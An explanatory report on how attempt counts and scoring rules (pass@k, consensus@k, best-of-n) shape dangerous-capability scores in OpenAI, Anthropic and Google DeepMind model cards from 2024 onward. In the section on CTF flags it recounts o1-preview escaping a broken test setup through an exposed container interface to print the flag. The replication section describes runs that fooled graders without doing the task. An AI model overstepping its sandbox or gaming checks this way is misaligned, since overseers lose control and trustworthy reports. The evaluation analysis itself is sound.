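# How many attempts? Repeated trials in the dangerous-capability results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026

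## What counts as an attempt, and how repeated attempts become one score

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone do serious harm. They publish the results in system cards, a term used here to include Google DeepMind's model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports. Cyber tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises in which the model has to recover a hidden string, so that a program can check whether it succeeded. Biology tests consist largely of questions, many of them multiple choice, on topics such as why a laboratory protocol went wrong. Autonomy tests give the model a software engineering or machine-learning research task to do on its own. For some tests, the developer sets an alert threshold in advance, a result that triggers a closer review of whether the model has reached a dangerous level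 of capability.

A language model generates its output partly at random, so the same model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. They have to choose how many runs to do and how to combine the successes and failures into one score, and either choice can change the same model's score a lot.

Here, an attempt is one complete, independent run of a model on a task from the start. System cards also call this a "rollout", "run" or "sample", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "trial".

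### pass@1, pass@k and "solved at least once"

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks in the test. Despite the name, testers usually estimate it from many attempts. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is c/n.

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, again averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A developer that reports a task as solved at least once is using the same rule with k equal to every attempt it made.

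The table shows the chance that a model solves a task at least once within various attempt budgets (the number of attempts the tester allows per task). It covers a task that the model solves in 1% of attempts, a harder task and an easier one.

| Attempts allowed | Task solved in 0.1% of attempts | Task solved in 1% of attempts | Task solved in 10% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
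| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 75 | 7% | 53% | over 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99% |

So a tester who allows 10 attempts will probably record the 1% task as unsolved, and one who allows 200 will probably record it as solved. The budget matters much less when the success rate is far above or below 1%. A model that solves a task half the time will almost certainly solve it within ten attempts, and a model that solves a task once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail within any budget in the table.

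Because pass@k is an average over tasks, the average pass@1 does not determine it. Suppose a test has ten tasks and a model has a pass@1 of 10%. If it solves every task in a tenth of attempts, its pass@10 is 65%. If it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, its pass@10 is still 10%. (What a published pass@k does allow a reader to infer about pass@1 comes up later, with the comparisons that depend on it.)

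The gap can be large on real tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, along with a set of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, it produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

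The obvious way to measure pass@10 is to make ten attempts at each task and count the tasks with a success. That is correct on average but noisy, since each task contributes either 0 or 1 and nothing in between. The Codex paper, which credits the metric itself to earlier work by Kulal and others, uses a better method: make n attempts, where n is at least k and preferably much larger, count the c successes, and calculate

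1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, out of the n made, that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one success. If there are fewer than k failures, every group must include a success and the estimate is 1. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 with k up to 100.

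Suppose the 1% task yields exactly 2 successes in 200 attempts. The share of groups of ten that miss both is (190 × 189)/(200 × 199), or about 0.902, so the estimate of pass@10 is 9.8%. The true value is 9.6%. From the same 200 attempts the tester can also estimate pass@1 at 1% and pass@100 at 75%, though the true pass@100 is 63%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the 200 attempts would equal the true value, but a single estimate can be far off. With one success in the 200, the estimate of pass@100 would have been 50%, and with none it would have been zero.

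Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low an answer on average. The curve bends, so an unlucky run of attempts lowers the result by more than an equally lucky one raises it. For the 1% task with n = 200 and k = 100, this estimate averages about 55%, while the true value is 63%. They also found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. A model can therefore score higher on this estimate just because its developer took more samples, which makes it harder to compare models fairly.

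When n equals k, the formula gives 0 for a task with no successes and 1 for any other, so a count of tasks solved at least once is the noisiest form of pass@k. After 75 attempts, the task with a 1% success rate has a roughly even chance of being included in that count.

Comparisons also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples help when a single success is enough. A temperature chosen for one of these scores can therefore understate the model's ability on the other.

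### Consensus@k

When a question has a short list of possible answers, a tester can ask it several times and score only the most common answer. The accuracy of that answer across k attempts is called consensus@k, or cons@k. OpenAI (2024) reported several multiple-choice biology tests as consensus@32 in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini. Researchers outside the developers mostly call the method self-consistency or majority voting.

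pass@k can only rise as k grows. Consensus@k can go either way, because the right answer has to be more common than every wrong one, and one correct answer among 32 counts for nothing if the other 31 agree on something else. The 1% task shows the difference starkly. If it were a multiple-choice question, some wrong option would be far more common than the right one, and consensus@100 would be practically zero while pass@100 was 63%.

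*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) examines how voting affects the score on a whole test. Adding votes pushes accuracy towards 100% on questions where the right answer is the model's most likely answer, and towards zero on questions where a wrong answer is more likely. When a test contains both kinds of question, the overall score can rise and then fall as votes are added. The paper reports this pattern for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on real multiple-choice sets.

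A small example shows the same effect. Suppose every question has two options, and the model picks the right one 90% of the time on six questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other four. Its pass@1 is 70%. The score rises to 72.4% with three votes, then falls to 72.2% with five and 68.5% with fifteen. With unlimited votes it would be 60%, because the model would get every easier question right and every harder one wrong.

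*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) took 64 answers per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting among the 64 answers raised the average score slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The averages still rose because the gains, though on fewer questions, were larger. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points.

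Those models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. They are very different from the models in system cards, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning makes a model's answers to the same question less varied, and that it cut by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems on which a vote could change the result. So consensus@k is probably closer to pass@1 for recent reasoning models than it was for their predecessors, but we can't tell how close, or which is higher, without both figures for the same model.

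### Best-of-n

Some tasks have a graded result, such as how fast a piece of code runs, so "at least one success" has no obvious meaning. Best-of-n instead takes the highest score among n attempts. If 1% of attempts at such a task score 1.0 and the rest score 0.2, the mean score is about 0.21, while best-of-16 averages about 0.32.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), testers ran each task in RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research tasks, 24 times. They then repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs and took the highest score in each sample. The 16 runs, at two hours each, represent an agent that has 32 hours and can keep its best result. For one task the testers averaged the scores instead, because the agent could not see its scores and so could not have known which result to keep.

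As that exception shows, both best-of-n and pass@k assume that somebody or something can recognise the good attempt. People also use "best-of-n" for picking one output out of n by a selection rule, in which case the benefit of extra attempts depends on how good the rule is. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the programming problems with a single sample. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 samples per problem and chose the one with the highest average probability under the model, it solved 44.5%. When they instead chose a sample that passed the unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works), it solved 77.5%, so most of the gain from 100 samples depended on having a reliable check.

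### Limits and retries inside an attempt

An attempt at a CTF may run to dozens of commands, and a tester can limit its length separately from the number of attempts. A step limit caps the number of actions, a token limit caps the text the model can read or write, and a time limit caps the duration. In the o1 card, for instance, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each CTF, with up to 60 rounds of tool use in each attempt. The resulting score is pass@12, and the 60-round limit helps to determine p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A more generous limit on each attempt can raise both pass@1 and pass@k.

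The computing resources available during a test also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and least resources.

Retries inside an attempt are harder to classify. A model that uses tools works through a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Many scaffolds repeat a step that has failed. Google DeepMind's scaffold for Gemini 3 Pro retried a step up to five times when the model's output would not parse or failed validation, and gave the model the error message. Google DeepMind is right not to count these retries towards the attempt budget, because they let the model fix malformed commands but don't give it five chances at the flag.

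The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in OpenAI's o1 card are harder to classify. Each model had up to five tries at producing a candidate patch, and OpenAI averaged the results over three trials and reported them as pass@1. That label is defensible because the model could not see the tests that decided whether its patch was correct. If the scaffold had been able to run those tests between tries, the score would in effect have been pass@5.

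### Attempts that count and attempts that only reduce noise

A phrase like "30 trials per task" can describe two different procedures. The developer may have averaged the 30 results, in which case the extra attempts make the estimate of pass@1 more precise without changing its expected value. Or it may have credited the model with any task it solved at least once. On the 1% task, the expected score under averaging is 1% for any number of trials, while the second procedure gives the model a 26% chance of a full point after 30 trials.

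In the estimator, n is the number of attempts made and k is the scoring rule, and a report should give both. The metric comes from research on code generation. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on benchmarks in that field, observes that most reported scores are pass@1 but that n varies widely. For example, StarCoder's developers took 200 samples per problem from openly available models and 20 from those available only through a paid interface.

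The o1 card uses repetition in both ways, sometimes with the same number of samples. In a manipulation game, OpenAI ran 32 samples per codeword "to minimize variance in grading" and averaged the results. Consensus@32 also uses 32 samples, but combines them into one answer and scores that. The card labels its long-form biology questions "avg of 200 trials", which is unambiguous.

The card's table of laboratory-related computer tasks, such as finding a virus's genome sequence online, is more confusing. Its columns are headed pass@10, but the caption describes a success rate over 10 rollouts, and some entries are 10% or 20%. With ten attempts at one task, the pass@10 estimate is 100% if any attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, so these entries must be success rates, which estimate pass@1.

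Developers differ in the same way on biology questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind asked each multiple-choice question several times, shuffled the order of the options, and reported the overall proportion of correct answers. This is pass@1, repeated to make the estimate more precise. OpenAI's consensus@32 takes a vote among the model's answers to each question and scores the result. The two methods could therefore produce different scores for the same model, even with the same questions and number of attempts.

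### Whether a model can do a task, and how often

Anthropic distinguishes between tests of whether a system can do a task at all and tests of whether it can still do it reliably. For reliability, which is the main concern with a customer-service agent, it suggests a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A model that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed in all three of three attempts only 42% of the time.

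A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to know whether the model can ever do the task, and a large attempt budget with an at-least-once rule suits that purpose. But a zero under that rule doesn't rule out the capability. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts will fail all of 75 attempts 47% of the time, and all of 200 attempts 13% of the time. Anthropic also warns that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task.

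How often the model succeeds affects more directly how useful the capability is. At a 1% success rate, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average for each success. That may be practical if a program can check each result, as it can with a hidden flag, and if failures don't alert the target. Someone who asks for a virology protocol and can't tell a sound one from a flawed one is limited to the pass@1 success rate, however many versions the model writes. OpenAI used this distinction in 2024 to choose between pass@1 and pass@128 for its coding tests.

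## OpenAI in 2024: GPT-4o and o1-preview

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August 2024. Five weeks later it published the card for o1-preview and o1-mini, which, unlike GPT-4o, were trained to reason at length before answering. Both cards follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which it rated each model low, medium, high or critical on cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated GPT-4o low on everything except persuasion, which it rated borderline medium. It rated the o1 models low on cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium on the other two.

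OpenAI based those ratings partly on automated tests, which varied in how many attempts they allowed and how they were scored. Several of these attempt counts and scoring rules changed between August and September.

| Test | GPT-4o card | o1-preview card |
|---|---|---|
| CTFs | 10 attempts, up to 30 rounds of tool use each | pass@12, up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on lab knowledge | consensus@10 | consensus@32 |
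| Multiple-choice questions on lab protocols and cloning | none | consensus@32 |
| Long-form biology questions | people answered, with or without the model | mean of 200 trials |
| Lab-related computer tasks | none | success rate over 10 runs, under the heading "pass@10" |
| Coding interview | pass@100 | pass@1 and pass@128 |
| Interview, multiple choice | consensus@32 | consensus@32 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | pass@1 | pass@1, with up to five tries at a patch, mean of 3 trials |
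| Autonomous replication tasks | 100 trials | success rate over 100 trials |

### From 10 attempts to 12, and from 30 rounds to 60

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 CTFs. With 10 attempts at each, the model completed 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. The card doesn't use the term pass@10, but "given 10 attempts at each task" almost certainly means the same thing.

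For the o1 models, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts and doubled the rounds of tool use within each attempt. It gave no reason for either change. It also used a new set of "over a hundred" challenges, which included a miscellaneous category. A near-final version of o1-preview completed 26.7% of the high-school challenges, 0% of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version reached 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%.

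The increase from 10 attempts to 12 can't have mattered much. Each further attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before it, so pass@12 is at most 1.2 times pass@10. Taking GPT-4o's scores at face value, two more attempts per task would have raised its 19% to at most 22.8%, and its 1% to at most 1.2%. Two extra attempts can add at most 6.7 percentage points to any score, and a task gains that much only if the model solves it in about 9% of attempts. The near-final and final versions of o1-preview differ by 16 points on the high-school set with the same number of attempts and rounds, so late changes to the model made a much bigger difference than two extra attempts could.

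Tool rounds are harder to account for because they change the success rate of a single attempt, and no formula bounds that change. Suppose a model solves a task in 2% of attempts. Its pass@10 is 18.3% and its pass@12 is 21.5%. If more tool rounds per attempt raise the success rate to 4%, pass@12 rises to 38.7%.

The 30 extra rounds might also make no difference. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o tended to fail by sticking with a strategy that wasn't working, missing a key insight, executing a plan poorly, or printing files so large that they filled its context window (the text it can take into account at once). More rounds don't help once the context window is full, and a model stuck on a bad plan probably gains more from a fresh start. More rounds would help a model that was still debugging a sound plan when it hit the limit. OpenAI didn't report how many attempts ended that way at 30 rounds or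 at 60, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the longer attempts contributed.

With only 12 attempts per task, OpenAI's pass@12 is also at its noisiest (in 2025 it would begin estimating pass@12 from 16 attempts).

### Why the coding interview gets 128 attempts

OpenAI explains its choice of scoring rule in only two places in the o1 card. In one, it justifies using pass@128 for 18 coding problems from its research engineer interviews. Candidates see the unit tests as part of the problem, so a model can generate 128 programs, run the tests on all of them and, in OpenAI's words, "only submit those that pass the unit tests".

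The other explanation concerns SWE-bench, where the tests are hidden from the model, as they would be from an engineer working only from a bug report. A model with 128 candidate fixes could not use the tests to choose which one to submit, so OpenAI uses pass@1.

An extra attempt should count only if whoever is using the model could pick out the successful one. This is a good rule, and more specific than a general preference for measuring the most a model can do, but it doesn't set how many attempts to allow. If the tests are visible, a candidate with a bigger budget could run 1,000 programs as easily as 128. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 128, or why it had used 100 for GPT-4o a month earlier.

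By then, large budgets had made the coding interview almost useless for comparing models. GPT-4o already scored 95% at pass@100, which left later models five points of room. OpenAI measured the improvement at pass@1 instead, where the version of o1-preview without safety training ("pre-mitigation" in the card) beat GPT-4o by 15 percentage points. (The 95% is itself a little odd. If the August test had the same 18 problems, solving 17 of them would give 94.4%. OpenAI may have made more than 100 attempts at each and estimated pass@100 from those, or it may have used a different set.)

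### Flags can be checked

OpenAI doesn't apply its reasoning to CTFs, but most of it also applies to them. A competition accepts the right flag and rejects anything else, so a player who runs a model 12 times can tell which run worked. By that argument, pass@12 is a fair score, and so is pass@k for any larger k. The main difference from the interview is that each CTF attempt acts on a machine. A tester can start every attempt with a fresh copy of that machine, which an attacker with one live target can't do.

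The check has a weakness, because it confirms that the model found the flag but not how. In one attempt by pre-mitigation o1-preview, the challenge container failed to start because of a bug in the test setup. The model scanned the network for it and found that a misconfiguration had left the control interface for the host machine's containers open. It used that interface to launch a new copy of the broken container with a command that printed the flag.

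That case was an accident, but unintended solutions were common. OpenAI says most of the solutions the o1 models found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, and that this partly explains why the models did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. One challenge called for an advanced Python technique, but a simple trick also solved it.

OpenAI was right to count solutions that used shortcuts, since an attacker would use them too, but they make the scores harder to interpret. With 12 attempts and an at-least-once rule, a task counts as solved if the model happens to find a shortcut once, and the score then reflects flaws in the challenge as well as the skill it was meant to test.

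### Biology answers mostly can't

OpenAI's rule would exclude pass@k for most biology questions, because their answers have no equivalent of a flag. Pass@k is also a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because 32 random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Consensus@32 avoids both problems because it relies only on a selection that a user could make. Someone with no answer key can still ask a question 32 times and use the most common answer. OpenAI doesn't make this argument, but its choice of consensus@32 is consistent with the reason it gave for the interview.

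*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, shows how much results depend on having a way to check answers. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, problems from a mathematics test called MATH. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing a final answer by majority vote, or with a second model that scored the candidates, improved accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. The model produced correct answers to most of the problems, but the selection methods often failed to pick them.

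The problem is slightly less serious in biology, because a person with a laboratory can try the suggested fix and see whether the experiment works. This check is slow and expensive, so they might manage three or four tries. The relevant number for them is probably pass@k with a very small k, but OpenAI reported neither that nor pass@1 for its multiple-choice biology tests.

OpenAI reported consensus@32 on ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about troubleshooting lab protocols. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, o1-mini 67.6%, the near-final o1-preview 73.1% and the final o1-preview 81%. Without pass@1 for the same models, we can't tell whether the voting helped or by how much. On a second set of 33 questions about molecular cloning, four of the five model versions scored 39.4% and the other scored 36.4%, a difference of one question.

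OpenAI doesn't discuss how it handled tied votes, but its published scores suggest that it gave half credit for two-way ties. Pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA, which matches 80.5 correct answers out of 108, whereas 80 would give 74.1% and 81 would give 75.0%. On QuantBench, a 25-question reasoning test that OpenAI scored by consensus@16, pre-mitigation o1-mini's 50% also equals a fractional count, 12.5 correct answers. Ties are possible when the number of votes is even, and half credit for one is worth two percentage points on a 25-question test.

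GPT-4o appears in both cards, so a few of its scores can be compared directly. On multiple-choice questions about tacit lab knowledge (things people learn at the bench and rarely write down), it scored 69% at consensus@10 in August and 66.7% at consensus@32 in September. If the questions were the same, the extra votes didn't help. But its score on the interview's multiple-choice questions also fell, from 61% to 59.8%, even though OpenAI used consensus@32 both times. That is a difference of one question out of 97, and the drop in the tacit-knowledge score could also be noise.

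*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that majority voting is of limited use when answers don't fall into a small number of discrete options. For its long-form questions about creating a biological threat, OpenAI instead averaged accuracy over 200 trials. Averaging doesn't correct for any bias in the grader, which was pre-mitigation o1-preview, one of the models under test. OpenAI did check the model's grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjust it in response.

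### A success rate labelled pass@10

The o1 card has a table of success rates on three lab-related computer tasks: using AlphaFold (a program that predicts protein structures), downloading the genome sequence of an Ebola strain, and ordering DNA from the supplier Twist. The card mislabels these rates as pass@10.

The error matters because the two readings lead to different conclusions. The table gives 27 results, for nine combinations of model and scaffold on the three tasks, and seven are above zero. As success rates, three of these are 100%, one is 20% and three are 10%. Under a real pass@10 rule, all seven would be 100%, and each task would have at least one system that could do it. OpenAI concluded that models "cannot yet automate biological agentic tasks". That is a reasonable summary of the success rates, since even the most reliable systems scored zero on at least one task, but it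 would have looked much less secure beside seven scores of 100%.

By January 2025, OpenAI had partly corrected the label. The column headings in the *o3-mini system card*'s table no longer mention pass@10, but the caption still describes the results as "a success rate over 10 rollouts (pass@10)". The number of rollouts also looks wrong. The new rows contain entries of 17%, 83% and 92%, and ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. Twelve runs would give those figures, after rounding, from 2, 10 and 11 successes. OpenAI probably ran the newer models 12 times and left the old caption in place.

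### Five tries at a patch

The pass@1 label on SWE-bench raises a different problem, which has to do with what goes on inside a single attempt.

In August OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 19% on SWE-bench at pass@1. Five days later it published *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a post about a cleaned-up version of the test. Each SWE-bench task comes from a resolved bug report in an open-source Python project, and the grader runs the tests that the project's maintainers wrote for their own fix. Some of those tests reject valid solutions, and some of the bug reports leave out information that the solution needs. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest.

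GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original, using the same scaffold. Removing bad tasks, which also made the set somewhat easier, doubled the score without changing the number of attempts allowed.

That scaffold was Agentless, which OpenAI used again for the o1 models. As Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Agentless*, for each bug it by default asks the model for four sets of places in the code that might need editing and generates ten patches for each set, 40 in all. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then those that pass a test the model has written to reproduce the bug. It submits the most common patch among those left, so a single attempt at pass@1 can involve choosing from 40 candidate patches.

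This is still consistent with OpenAI's rule, since the selection uses only information that a working engineer would have. The selection is also fairly weak. Xia and colleagues tried the scaffold on 300 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset. For 213 of them, the model wrote a test that appeared to reproduce the bug, but the maintainers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests. OpenAI used version 1.0 of Agentless and doesn't say how many patches it sampled, so the default of 40 may not apply to its results.

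OpenAI also gave the model five tries per bug. According to the o3-mini system card, OpenAI averaged the pass rates of all the samples that contained a patch, ignored the empty ones, and automatically gave a task zero only if every try was empty. The o1 card is less clear. It counts the result as incorrect if the model "fails after 5 attempts", which sounds a lot like pass@5.

Suppose a model makes five attempts to fix a bug. Two produce no patch, and one of the other three is correct. Ordinary pass@1 would be 1/5, OpenAI's method gives 1/3, and a rule that requires only one success would give 1. The published score is therefore the success rate among attempts that produced a patch. It isn't pass@5, but it overstates the performance of a model that often returns nothing. The effect was probably noticeable, because OpenAI says the error rate makes little difference with its later in-house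 scaffold, "unlike Agentless".

On this measure, pre-mitigation o1-preview scored 38.4%, the near-final version with safety training scored 28.4%, and the final version scored 41.4%. Each score is the average of three trials on 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI left out the other 23 because of technical trouble. The chart also shows 33.2% for GPT-4o, which comes from the blog post and is based on a single run on all 500 tasks.

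OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions. Repeated attempts help little on such a problem unless the model guesses the name or has seen the answer in training. OpenAI found signs of this exposure in training in every frontier model it checked.

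### A hundred trials and a manual review

To test autonomous replication, OpenAI asked the models to complete tasks such as setting up a server running an open-source language model, or building a proxy that passes requests on to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI reported a 0% success rate for GPT-4o over 100 trials. A model with a success rate of 3% or more would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 100. GPT-4o also failed all ten trials on a selection of machine-learning tasks from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This is much weaker evidence, because by the same 5% threshold, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

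The 0% on replication is the score after staff read the runs. A few of GPT-4o's runs passed the automatic grader, but staff found that the model hadn't done the task. In one case it had started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement to get output from a language model. The o1 models also passed the grader occasionally, and OpenAI rejected those runs for similar reasons, such as using an easier model than the one specified.

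Manual reviews like this matter more as the number of attempts increases. If a grader wrongly passes one run in a hundred, the average success rate is only one percentage point too high, but the chance of at least one false pass in 100 trials is 63%. Without manual review, a score that counts a task as solved if any attempt passes would often have credited these models with replication tasks they couldn't do.

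OpenAI's chart of the replication tasks slightly overstates the o1 models' success rates for another reason. To keep the chart readable, OpenAI plotted only the higher of the success rates before and after safety training. Taking the higher of two noisy measurements overstates the result on average. If both versions had a true success rate of 50% and were tested 100 times each, the chart would overstate that rate by about 3 percentage points on average.

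METR found in its own tests of o1-preview that the number of chances within a run can matter too. With a simple scaffold, the model did worse than the best public models. METR then made changes to the scaffold that included selecting among several options at each step, and o1-preview performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison. Each run of the adapted scaffold still counts as one attempt.

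## Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2024

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* appeared in March 2024, five months before the GPT-4o card. It covers three models, and Anthropic ran the dangerous-capability tests on the largest, Claude 3 Opus, using a version that refused fewer requests. Anthropic set alert thresholds for ASL-3, the level of its Responsible Scaling Policy at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It defined the autonomy and cyber thresholds as minimum success rates, unlike OpenAI in its 2024 cards.

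### One success in ten, one in five

The autonomy test had five tasks. One was to write a program that copies itself between poorly protected machines and steals API keys (the passwords that software uses to access a service). Another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's API. To reach the threshold, a model had to pass at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five, "with at least a 10% pass rate", which Anthropic explains as succeeding in one in ten attempts.

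A 10% pass rate requires only one success if the tester makes exactly ten attempts, which is the same rule as pass@10. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 40% chance of passing. Errors in the other direction are also likely near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% on all five tasks would pass three or more of them only 77% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with a rate of 20%.

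Anthropic sometimes made fewer than ten attempts, either because the model kept failing to make meaningful progress or because further attempts couldn't change the outcome. The second reason is sound, since three failed tasks decide the outcome. The first relies on staff judgement, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail its first five attempts 59% of the time. Besides counting failures, staff also saw Opus give up, invent facts and make simple mistakes. They sometimes gave it easier versions of the tasks, because failing an easier version would rule out success on the full one. Opus passed an easier version of the fake-API task that didn't require it to register a misspelled domain or put the service online.

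Anthropic concluded that Opus had failed at least three of the five tasks. It didn't publish the number of attempts or the success rate for each task. It tested several versions of the model in successive rounds, and didn't say whether the ten attempts had to come from one round.

For cyber, the threshold was success "at least 1 of 5 times" in at least two of six classes of tests on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Security experts also had to judge that the successful transcripts showed the intuition of a security researcher. "1 of 5" could mean at least one success in five attempts or a success rate of at least 20%. The only score Anthropic gives, 30% for Opus on one vulnerability task, suggests the threshold was a success rate. Five all-or-nothing attempts can only produce multiples of 20%, and a score of 30% requires at least ten attempts.

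The two readings imply different thresholds. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but a 26% chance of at least two in ten.

Opus's 30% success rate was above the required rate, but Anthropic's experts weren't concerned because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. OpenAI's staff later reviewed runs manually and discarded those that had fooled the grader. Anthropic's experts had the harder task of judging whether a real success was evidence of the dangerous skill, and readers can't reproduce that judgment from the success rate.

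The biology thresholds had no minimum success rate. One was a 25% improvement over Claude 2.1, an earlier model, on either of two question sets. The other was an accuracy gain of more than 25% for people using the model, compared with using Google alone. Anthropic doesn't give an attempt count for the question sets or mention voting.

Anthropic did use voting elsewhere in the card. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus scored 53.3% normally and 59.5% with a majority vote over 32 answers. An addendum from October 2024 gives results on the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. A vote over 64 answers raised the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 16.0% to 27.6% but lowered the older Claude 3 Sonnet from 1.8% to 0.6%, nearly doubling the gap between them. If Anthropic had scored its biology questions by vote, the jump from a weaker model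 to a stronger one could have looked larger.

### The addenda give no counts

Anthropic published two addenda to the card in 2024, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and for an upgraded version of it in October. Neither gives an attempt count, a minimum success rate or a numerical result for the biology or cyber tests. In June Anthropic mentioned quantitative "thresholds of concern" without stating them. In October it reported that the model had improved on certain types of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. Neither model had triggered the policy's full testing protocol, which may be why the addenda are so short.

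Anthropic also changed its autonomy test, replacing the five replication tasks with software engineering, which it regarded as a precursor to autonomy. The model passed a task if its code passed tests written in advance. Anthropic describes a similar internal coding test in more detail. In that test, the model couldn't see the tests its code had to pass, but it could run the code and correct mistakes before submitting. Opus solved 38% of the problems, the June model 64% and the October model 78%. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts those percentages are based on.

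The October addendum is much more precise about benchmarks for ordinary work. It reports 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified as pass@1, and distinguishes pass@k from pass^k for a customer-service test. It also compares two limits on the number of steps within an attempt. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the upgraded model succeeded 14.9% of the time with 15 steps and 22% with 50. Anthropic improved the prompt at the same time, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain.

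### Google DeepMind and rare successes

Google DeepMind had described tests of this kind in its report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023). The models attempted CTFs with access to a command line, and agents built on them attempted tasks that involved acquiring resources and improving themselves. The report summarizes the results only in words, without attempt counts. The largest model could solve various entry-level CTFs, and the agents weren't close to succeeding on most of the other tasks.

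A result of "not close" is hard to turn into a probability, because a model may complete a long task so rarely that even a hundred attempts produce no successes. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024), which tested Gemini 1.0 models, used two methods to estimate such small probabilities. One splits a task into milestones and estimates the chance of passing each. In the other, a human expert picks the best of several model outputs as the agent works.

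Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. It will finish the whole task once in 1,000 attempts on average, so a tester who makes 100 full attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success. But if the tester can start the agent just before each milestone, 100 short runs from each starting point will produce about ten successes each, and multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 0.1%. This estimate is only right if the agent's chance of passing a later milestone doesn't depend on how it got there. It also leaves out any solution that skips a milestone, like the one o1-preview found when its CTF container failed to start.

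Expert selection is harder to interpret. If an expert chooses among ten outputs at each of three steps and the agent then succeeds, an unaided agent would make the same three choices once in 1,000 attempts. That estimate is too low if other outputs would also have worked. If three of the ten outputs were good at every step, the chance would be 2.7%, or 27 times as high. The aided run is still informative about a different threat, a skilled person working with the model. But its success shouldn't count as pass@10, because pass@10 allows ten complete attempts, while the expert chooses among ten outputs at every step within an attempt.

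### Cybench

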